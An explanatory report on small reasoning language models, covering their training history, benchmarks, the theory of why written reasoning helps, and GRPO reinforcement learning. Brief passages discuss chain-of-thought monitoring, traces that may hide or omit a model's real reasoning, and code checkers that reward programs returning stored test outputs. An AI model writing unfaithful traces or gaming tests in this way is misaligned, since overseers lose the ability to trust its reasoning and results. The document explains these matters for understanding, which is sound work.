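# Small language models trained to reason: methods, gains, and whether their reasoning traces are faithful

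## What small reasoning models are and how they appeared

A small reasoning model is a language model with at most a few billion parameters that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train these models mainly on mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the results. They report that the best small models now achieve scores on those problems that required a model several hundred times larger in early 2025.

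### The basic vocabulary

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Its parameters are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine which token it is likely to choose. A model with "1.5B" in its name has 1.5 billion parameters. The parameters are arranged in layers, which are processing steps that run in order. An ordinary model runs through all its layers once for each new token.

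Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages, books and code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate written responses to questions, using a much smaller dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning models, the scorer is usually a simple program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The starting model is the model that reasoning training begins from.

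The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, also known as the chain of thought. Take a problem in the style of a school competition: how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10? An invented trace, much shorter than most real ones, might run like this:

> Call the digits a, b, c, with a at least 1 and a + b + c = 10. Put d = a − 1, so d + b + c = 9 and all three are at least 0. The number of solutions is 11 choose 2, which is 55. So the answer is 55. Wait, a digit can't be bigger than 9. b and c are fine, since a uses up at least 1. But d = 9 means a = 10, which isn't a digit. So one of the 55 has to go. Let me check by counting directly. If a = 1 then b + c = 9, 10 ways. If a = 2, 9 ways. Down to a = 9, 2 ways. 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 54. Good. The answer is 54.

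Real traces read much the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes one in which the model, while solving an equation with nested square roots, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the beginning of the derivation. Nobody had put instructions to do this in the training data. The word "wait" hardly appeared in the model's early traces and became frequent only late in the reinforcement learning.

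A program scoring the invented trace would check only whether its final answer, 54, matches the reference answer. A trace that reached 54 through two errors that cancelled out would therefore get the same score.

### What counts as small, and why anyone wants it

Researchers do not agree on how few parameters a reasoning model must have to count as small. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Study into Small Reasoning Language Models*, reserved the term for models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, while Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, set the limit at 3 billion. This report uses "small" for models of up to about 4 billion parameters, so that it includes Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which developers of smaller models often use for comparison. It also covers some models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for comparison, always with their size given. For scale, DeepSeek-R1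 has 671 billion parameters.

Memory is the most concrete reason for wanting a small model. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 GB. Standard compression reduces that to around 18 GB, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*. The article also cites an estimate that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use only about 6 GB, which has to hold both the model and its working cache. By the same arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter model needs 6 GB uncompressed, which leaves no room for the cache, and about 2 GB compressed, which fits easily.

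A model's memory use depends on the size of each parameter as well as the number of parameters. PrismML fit its 27-billion-parameter Bonsai model into 3.9 GB by cutting each parameter to about one bit, and in the company's own tests the model kept 90 percent of the original's performance. Google took a more usual approach with its Gemma 4 family, which includes "Effective 2B" and "Effective 4B" versions for phones and single-board computers, according to HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*.

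Running a model on a device such as a phone also makes each extra call nearly free and keeps the user's data on the device. This matters for programs that act on a user's behalf, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task. When the model runs in the cloud, each call is billed by the token, adds network delay, and sends screen contents or documents off the device. Zhuang and colleagues give similar reasons for their interest in half-billion-parameter models, and add energy use.

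Small models also make reasoning research cheaper. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, put the training cost of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, VibeThinker-1.5B, at $7,800. DeepSeek estimates that the reasoning training of R1 and its precursor cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Neither figure includes pretraining the starting model, so both understate the cost of building such a system from scratch. But a university group can start from an existing pretrained model, and $7,800 is within its reach. Xu, Zhou and colleagues make the same argument, saying that large models have concentrated frontier research in a few companies, while universities with good researchers lack the hardware.

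### From self-taught rationales to DeepSeek-R1

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates today's reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed a model about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale, meaning a short explanation followed by an answer, for each of thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the model on the rationales that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model scored within half a percentage point of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

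In this loop, the model learned nothing from questions it never got right. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. This helped, most visibly on arithmetic. It also meant that some of the training text was written to justify a known answer but presented as the reasoning that produced it, which bears on whether reasoning traces are faithful.

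STaR used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, partly because it was large enough to produce passable rationales to train on. The older and smaller GPT-2 could not get this self-training loop started even on arithmetic. In 2022, there was decent reason to think that a model under 4 billion parameters was too weak to teach itself this way.

Two years later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that needs less memory than the standard one. The standard method used a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. The model in the paper had 7 billion parameters and wrote fairly ordinary step-by-step solutions; the long,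 self-correcting traces came later.

The public first encountered reasoning models through OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought before responding, and reported that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent thinking on each question. On the 2024 papers of a hard high-school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons, and outsiders had to guess at the details of the method.

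On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 with a technical report. The report also describes R1-Zero, an experimental precursor trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero still developed long reasoning traces that included checking and backtracking. R1 was far too large for most people to run. For small models, the more important part of the release was six distilled models, made by fine-tuning existing open models on text that R1's training pipeline had produced. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest was based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek released its code and models under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone could read R1's traces, and DeepSeek expressly allowed others to train on its output.

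### From the replications to late 2026

Efforts to replicate DeepSeek R1 began immediately. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from early February, cites two open efforts from January: Open R1, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and a project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whose title mentions a 7-billion-parameter model and only 8,000 training examples. A longer replication report, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), followed in March. Sceptical work appeared nearly as quickly. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), from May, cites a paper by Hochlehnert and colleagues that offers "a sober look" at the field's progress and pitfalls.

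Later comparisons often include several small models from 2025, among them DeepScaleR, ProRL and Qwen3-1.7B. VibeThinker-1.5B joined them in November 2025, when its developers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo claimed that it scored slightly higher than the original R1 on three mathematics tests. Much of this work, including the smallest R1 distillation and Zhuang and colleagues' study of a half-billion-parameter model, starts from Qwen models, so the results may not hold for other starting models.

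VibeThinker-3B, from June 2026, is a specialized small reasoning model. Its developers fine-tuned a Qwen programming model on reasoning traces written by a teacher model, then trained it with several rounds of reinforcement learning. They report mathematics scores close to those of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that the model falls well behind its large rivals on questions that need broad factual knowledge.

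MiniCPM5-2B is smaller still. The MiniCPM RL Team found that ordinary GRPO training stopped improving it after about 150 steps. They also found that a modified recipe, which brings back a second network to judge the attempts, raised its scores above Qwen3.5-4B's on some tests. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B trails the smaller VibeThinker-3B on competition mathematics but leads it on graduate-level science, 76.2 to 70.2.

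### The tests behind the scores

Most of the scores reported in this field come from three benchmarks. One is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. Each year has two exams of 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so one line of code can check it and lucky guesses are rare. "AIME 2025" or "AIME25" means the 30 problems from 2025.

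With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model that samples its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Developers therefore run each problem many times and report the average, known as pass@1. DeepSeek and the VibeThinker-3B team both used 64 attempts per problem. Averaging evens out the randomness of sampling, but 30 problems are still not a broad sample of mathematics.

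LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming-contest problems. The model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. Because new problems keep being added, a score means little without the version or date range of the problems used. DeepSeek evaluated R1 on problems from August 2024 to January 2025, while the 2026 reports mostly use a release labelled v6.

GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at about the level of a doctoral student. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores around 25%, and a score of 40% is much less impressive than 40% on AIME. The questions require a lot of specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, and small models can store less of that knowledge than large ones.

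### Two open questions

It is unclear how much reasoning training improves models this small. Nearly all scores so far come from the models' own developers, who used short public tests. A higher score could reflect new ability, better use of ability the starting model already had, or a measurement method that inflates the result.

The other question is whether readers should believe the traces. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI suggested that people could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, assuming the chain is "faithful and legible". A faithful trace is a true account of how the model arrived at its answer. The invented trace about digit sums reads like one, with its slip, second thoughts and check. But the reward that trained R1-Zero covered only the final answer and the layout of the response, so it didn't require the written steps to be the ones that produced the answer.

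## Why writing out steps helps a small model

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, runs each token through the same fixed stack of layers. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. This is the best-understood reason why long traces raise scores on mathematics. It also matters for whether to trust the traces, because on hard enough problems some of the computation has to pass through the text.

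### How a result gets back to the first layer

Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers and moves up through the layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention copies in information about earlier tokens from the layer below, and a small network then transforms the mixture. Information never moves down, so if the model works out a result at layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use it, for the current token and all later ones.

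*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that, without writing, each update to the information a transformer is tracking must be stored in a higher layer than the last, until no layers remain. Writing out steps avoids this limit because the top layer's output determines the next token, which enters at layer 1 on the next run. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones.

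One such calculation starts with 3. Each step squares the current number, adds the next number on a list, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. With the list 5, 2, 7, 1, 9, the results are 14, 97, 23, 25 and 28. Getting 28 requires 25, which in turn requires 23. Adding up the same list would be much easier to split into parallel steps, since the order doesn't matter and several pairs can be added at the same time.

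Now suppose the list has 1,000 numbers, and a model with 28 layers can do one step per layer. If it writes nothing, the longest path from question to answer is 28 layers, so the model gets 28 steps into the list. If it writes 10,000 tokens first, it runs all 28 layers once for each token and once more for the answer, which makes the longest path 28 × 10,001 = 280,028 layers. At ten tokens per step, the trace has room for all 1,000 steps, and the model only has to fit each step into a few runs.

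A model can sometimes merge steps, so it isn't always limited to one step per layer. Mozer and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model can work this out for pairs in the first layer, for groups of four in the second, and so on, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained tiny transformers to combine a long list of moves, each of which acts like a rotation of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without writing out steps, models with 2 layers kept track for about 8 moves, those with 4 layers for about 30, and those with 8 layers for about 110. These models handled well over one move per layer, but the 2-layer limit stayed at about 8 however long the list was.

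### What the theorems prove

Theorists make the argument precise by treating one run through the layers as a circuit. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. Such circuits can count and add up long lists, but as far as anyone knows, they can't follow an arbitrarily long sequence of steps whose order matters. Essentially all known results put transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

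Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that no transformer of fixed depth can answer either task directly at every length, unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. They then constructed transformers that solve both by writing out ordinary mathematical working. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, at any problem length. Direct answers fail because a fixed number of layers cannot do enough of the work in parallel, not because the total amount of work is too large.

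How much a chain helps depends on how its length grows with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer of fixed depth can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding a list of numbers |
| About log n | At most slightly more | They found no reasoning problem that benefits |
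| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states | Following n shuffles of five objects |
| About n² | Solve some problems on networks | Deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Solving linear equations |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes out T steps. In the proof, the model writes down the output of each gate, which the paper describes as resetting that value's depth to zero, and then looks back for the two values that the next gate needs.

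A model trained on worked steps sees more information than one trained on answers alone, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another set of models to predict the intermediate results without feeding those results back in as text. On problems that are hard to parallelize, such as following a series of shuffles of five objects, these models still did worse than models that wrote the steps. The gap was largest for models with few layers.

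The theorems describe how a fixed model with limited numerical precision behaves as its inputs grow longer. Most of the impossibility results also assume that TC⁰ is smaller than certain complexity classes that contain it, which nearly everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results use an idealised form of attention and slightly altered layers. The theorems do not prove that a particular 28-layer model must fail on a particular AIME problem if it doesn't write out a reasoning trace. He et al., who extended the theory from worst cases to average accuracy, treat the limit for AIME as unknown.

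### What the theorems leave open

Even when a proof shows that suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. He and colleagues tested a version of the rotation task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, but their models without a chain reached only 25% on the longest inputs because training never found the solution. They also trained models to write down only every k-th intermediate result, and those models did no better than guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that a chain has to grow with the input. But a chain that records every second result also grows with the input, and combining two moves in one run is easy in theory, so for small k this looks more like another failure of training.

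The theorems also don't show that the written words have their ordinary meanings. They treat tokens as symbols that carry information from one run to the next, so they would hold for any code the model could read back. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use words in a private sense that nobody could decode. They expect current models to use words mostly as people do, because pretraining on human text makes this a strong habit. Even then, a trace may leave out some of the reasoning, possibly including the part a reader most wants to see.

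### Extra tokens with nothing in them

Extra tokens may help even when they have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a model with 4 layers and 34 million parameters to decide whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With lists of 12 strings, the model got 66% when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% when a row of dots came between the question and the answer.

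The model can use the dots because each one adds a position where its layers can compute. Each position can hold the sum of a different pair of items, and the next layer can check whether any third item completes a triple. Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held such results by freezing the trained model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, and reached 98% with 60% of them.

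A dot is the same regardless of what the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. They would not help with the squaring example above once it needed more sequential steps than the model has layers, and transformers with dots stay inside TC⁰.

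The skill was also hard to teach. Models trained only on rows of dots did no better than models without them. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in examples that spelled out the pair sums. Training on worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones mostly didn't carry over to dots. At the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on common benchmarks, but some large models now do benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about the position of a letter. Using a sequence of counting numbers as filler also raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on adding two numbers recalled from memory.

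Neither study shows an ordinary small reasoning model doing this. But given their results, a higher score after writing more doesn't show that the content of the extra text helped, because the model may have benefited from the added text regardless of what it said.

### Trying, checking and going back

Each written step is also a chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. When He and colleagues described the rotation task in words for Qwen3-32B, the model got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight, even with its reasoning chain intact. A long trace is therefore much more useful if the model also checks its work, as in the invented digit-sum trace.

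A long trace also lets a small model try several candidate answers. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. A wide enough network could test many candidates in parallel, while a small model can use a long trace to test them one after another with the same layers. If each approach to a problem works 30% of the time and the model can reliably tell when one has failed, three independent attempts would solve the problem about 66% of the time. The true gain is probably smaller, because real attempts are less independent and the model checking for mistakes is the same one that made them.

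*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites work which found that older models tended to commit to one line of reasoning and struggled to explore others. R1-Zero, by contrast, learned to backtrack during reinforcement learning.

Search and checking are useful even on problems a model could solve in a single run, so it is hard to tell why a given trace is long. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and the serial argument covers only necessity. A model might write three paragraphs of working for a sum it could have done in a single run, and the theorems don't show that its answer depends on those paragraphs.

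### Why small models need to write sooner

Small models usually have fewer layers, so they can do fewer sequential steps of computation before writing a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that their version of this measure closely tracks the number of layers across open models. Ordinary reinforcement learning and distillation leave the measure unchanged, so reasoning training can teach a small model to use its layers and its trace better, but it can't lengthen the computation the model can do without writing out steps.

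Width also matters, because a larger model can store more ready-made results and do more computations in parallel, so it may answer in one pass what a smaller model has to split into steps. He et al. replaced the traces of four reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with filler and made them answer immediately. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the largest did best. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found a similar trend on a box-swapping puzzle, but only with two swaps. With four or more, every capable model up to 14 billion parameters was guessing.

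The difference between small and large models is easy to overstate, though. In He and colleagues' test, removing the trace lowered all four models' MATH-500 scores by roughly the same amount, between 52 and 60 percentage points. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that models that use only some of their parameters for each token probably have less serial depth than models that use them all.

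### Where writing does not help

A model can do some tasks in one pass through its layers. Sorting messages into categories or pulling a name out of a document usually doesn't require a chain of dependent steps, and attention is very good at finding something that is already in the text. On tasks like these, a long trace mostly adds computation.

Missing knowledge is the more serious limit for a small model. Apart from the randomness of sampling, everything in a trace comes from the question and the model's parameters. If the model never stored the boiling point of some compound, 10,000 tokens of reasoning won't retrieve it, although they may produce a confident guess. Writing down related facts can help the model recall a stored fact that it doesn't produce when answering directly. The model can also use a trace to derive one fact from others, or to rule out wrong options on a multiple-choice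 test. But all of these require some relevant knowledge in the parameters.

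## Reinforcement learning from checked answers, step by step

Developers train most small reasoning models with GRPO or a close variant, which reinforces the attempts at a problem that score above the average for that problem. If every attempt is wrong, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. This happens on many problems when the model is weak, and much of the work on GRPO variants is about how to handle it.

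### One GRPO update

A rollout is one complete response that the model samples during training. GRPO starts with a group of rollouts for the same problem, usually between 4 and 16. A checking program gives each rollout a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

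> A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group's rewards. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Shao and colleagues kept most of the remaining machinery of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. For each token, training also computes a ratio ρ, which is the probability the model gives the token now divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. The token then contributes this amount to the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase:

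> min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits, which are 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2, a common choice. Raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout increases the objective only until ρ reaches 1.2. For a token in a wrong rollout, lowering the probability increases the objective only until ρ falls to 0.8. If an earlier update moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so clipping does not limit the correction.

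The limits matter because developers use each batch of rollouts for several updates. For example, *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) collected rollouts for 256 problems at a time and made four updates of 64 problems each. In the first update every ratio is 1, so the clip does nothing. By the fourth, the model differs from the version that generated the rollouts, so the ratios can reach the limits.

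The full objective averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the G rollouts in the group. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, write it in this form:

> J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL ]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The last term is a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's, so the penalty is zero when the two agree. That report also uses one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. JustRL and several other recent recipes omit the penalty.

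The formula scores the whole rollout, not individual steps. If nine steps are sound but an error in the tenth makes the answer wrong, the update lowers the probability of all ten. Over many rollouts this mostly averages out, because sound steps appear more often in rollouts with correct answers. But steps that don't affect the answer also get credit whenever it is right, so training has no direct way to remove them from the trace.

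### How a program checks an answer

For mathematics, the checker needs a problem with a known answer and a fixed place to find the model's answer. JustRL's prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box command, and a program compares the contents with the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Deciding what counts as equivalent is the hard part. A checker that only compares strings may reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A symbolic mathematics library can recognise that they are equal, but it takes more computing.

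He, Qu and colleagues checked answers by string matching during training. When they tested the finished models, they added a 3-billion-parameter model as a second judge to catch correct answers that string matching had rejected. When they trained with a more tolerant checker, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 45%, compared with 50% with string matching. They suggest that strict matching may push the model to be more precise. Both runs also included a length penalty, so the result may not hold without one.

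Answer matching also rewards lucky guesses, which are a bigger problem on multiple-choice questions than on AIME-style ones. A rising score doesn't prove that the checker works. Xu, Zhou and colleagues discuss a dispute over why a Qwen model appeared to improve when its rewards were incorrect.

For code, the checker runs the model's program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, typically giving a reward only if every test passes. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and access to other systems. The tests may miss a bug. For example, a sorting program that drops duplicates will pass if no test list contains any. A program can also pass by returning stored outputs for the test inputs instead of solving the problem, and training will reinforce this too. Correct programs can also fail, either because they exceed the time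 limit or because the problem has several valid outputs and the test accepts only one.

Many recipes add a small reward for following the required format. Carrino and colleagues gave 0.1 points for this and 1 point for a correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the smaller reward count for much more than its size suggests. If all eight answers are wrong and one of them also breaks the format, the rewards are seven 0.1s and a 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. The badly formatted answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get among seven correct ones, so the group trains the model on format at full strength without teaching it any mathematics.

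### When every attempt fails

With a simple right-or-wrong reward, if all eight answers in a group are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is 0. The group takes as much computing as any other but gives GRPO no learning signal. Researchers have several names for this, including "advantage collapse" (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026).

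If the model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of G attempts has no variance in reward, because all are right or all are wrong, is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups of eight are all wrong (0.98⁸). Doubling the group size to 16 only lowers this to 72%.

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 4 with no signal | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
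|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% or 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

A model's average success rate understates how many groups give no signal, because real datasets mix problems the model nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured the gap for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model averaged 32.5%. If every problem were equally hard, 56% of two-rollout groups would have identical rewards, but the measured figure was 90%. In a training run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups gave no signal, most of them because every answer was wrong.

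Nie and colleagues instead give every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes those answers less likely, and the researchers prove that on average this raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. After 200 steps with groups of four, the fixed values raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, averaged over seven runs, while group comparison reached only 28.4%. With groups of eight, fixed values reached 85.8% and group comparison 81.7%.

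These are large gains, but the starting score is oddly low for a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026. Carrino and colleagues found that an older Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gets 61% on the same test without reasoning training. Many of the larger model's early failures may have been badly formatted or unfinished answers, which are easier to fix than bad reasoning. Nie and colleagues didn't compare their remedy with the more common one of replacing the useless groups.

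### Choosing the problems

The simplest way to avoid useless groups is to filter the problems by difficulty before training. A developer can sample a few answers to each problem and drop the problems the model always or never solves, or filter by difficulty labels that come with the dataset.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) tested the second approach on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The MATH dataset grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. Training on levels 1 to 3 took about 45% as many steps as training on all five, and gave better overall accuracy at 0.5 billion parameters (21.5% against 18.7%) and at 1.5 billion (38.4% against 36.6%). At 3 billion, both scored about 47%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also did better on level 5 problems when trained only on levels 1 to 3 (14.9% against 12.5%). Training on a random sample of all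 five levels, cut to the size of the easy set, gave worse results than training on the full set, so using less data doesn't explain the gain.

Yadav and colleagues go too far in concluding that models this small hit a capacity boundary, a limit that no training method can get past. The developers of VibeThinker-1.5B, which has as many parameters as the middle model in that study, report that it solves most AIME problems after distillation and reinforcement learning. The starting model's success rate on the training problems seems a better explanation than its size. It's also unclear why hard problems would do harm, since a group of answers that are all wrong contributes nothing to the advantage. The damage may come from rare lucky successes, which get very large advantages, or from the format reward, which Yadav and colleagues also used.

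Filtering in advance can remove problems that are too hard at first but might become useful as the model changes during training. *DAPO* (2025) therefore filters during training, through dynamic sampling. It discards every group in which all or none of the answers are correct, and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full. Each update then has a full set of useful groups, but the model still has to generate the discarded ones. At a 2% success rate, it takes an average of nearly seven groups of eight, or about 54 rollouts, to get one group with both correct and incorrect answers.

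*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this method mostly discards the hardest problems, since they are the least likely to produce a mixed group. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of rollouts by problem, so that the model has more chances to answer the hard ones correctly.

### Changing how much each token counts

*DAPO* also raises the upper clipping limit but not the lower one. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the limit favors tokens that are already likely. JustRL uses an upper limit of 1.28. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the purpose of a higher limit as keeping the model's outputs diverse and preventing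 entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the rollouts in a group start to look alike, and fewer groups have any variance.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies two biases in GRPO's formula. The first comes from dividing by the length of each rollout. With an advantage of −0.58, each token of a wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.00058 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as letting the model dilute the penalty for a wrong answer by rambling. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. This bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, which many readers took as a sign of deeper thinking.

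The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops the division by length. *DAPO* deals with the same problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives each of them equal weight.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dr. GRPO removes this division too, so its advantage is the reward minus the group mean. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, this gives +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the result is the same, up to a constant factor, as an older method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Dr. GRPO also omits the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

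Whether the second effect counts as a bias depends on the goal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that, for large groups and ignoring clipping, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a one-percentage-point gain on a problem counts about 3.6 times as much when the success rate is 2% as when it is 50%. This weighting is undesirable if the goal is the highest average accuracy, but the extra weight on rare successes might help a weak model that fails most of its problems.

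MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO), which Xu, Zhou and colleagues used to train VibeThinker-1.5B, shifts the weight towards problems the model solves about half the time. They argue that the model has most to learn where its results are most uncertain. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, MGPO first measures how far p is from one half:

> D = p·log(p / 0.5) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p) / 0.5)

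It then multiplies every advantage in the group by a weight:

> w = exp(−λ·D)

At p = 0.5, D is 0 and the weight is 1. The weight falls as p moves away from 0.5, and it falls faster with a larger λ. With λ = 0, MGPO is ordinary GRPO. The table shows the advantages for a correct and a wrong answer in a group of eight, using λ = 1 and natural logarithms for MGPO.

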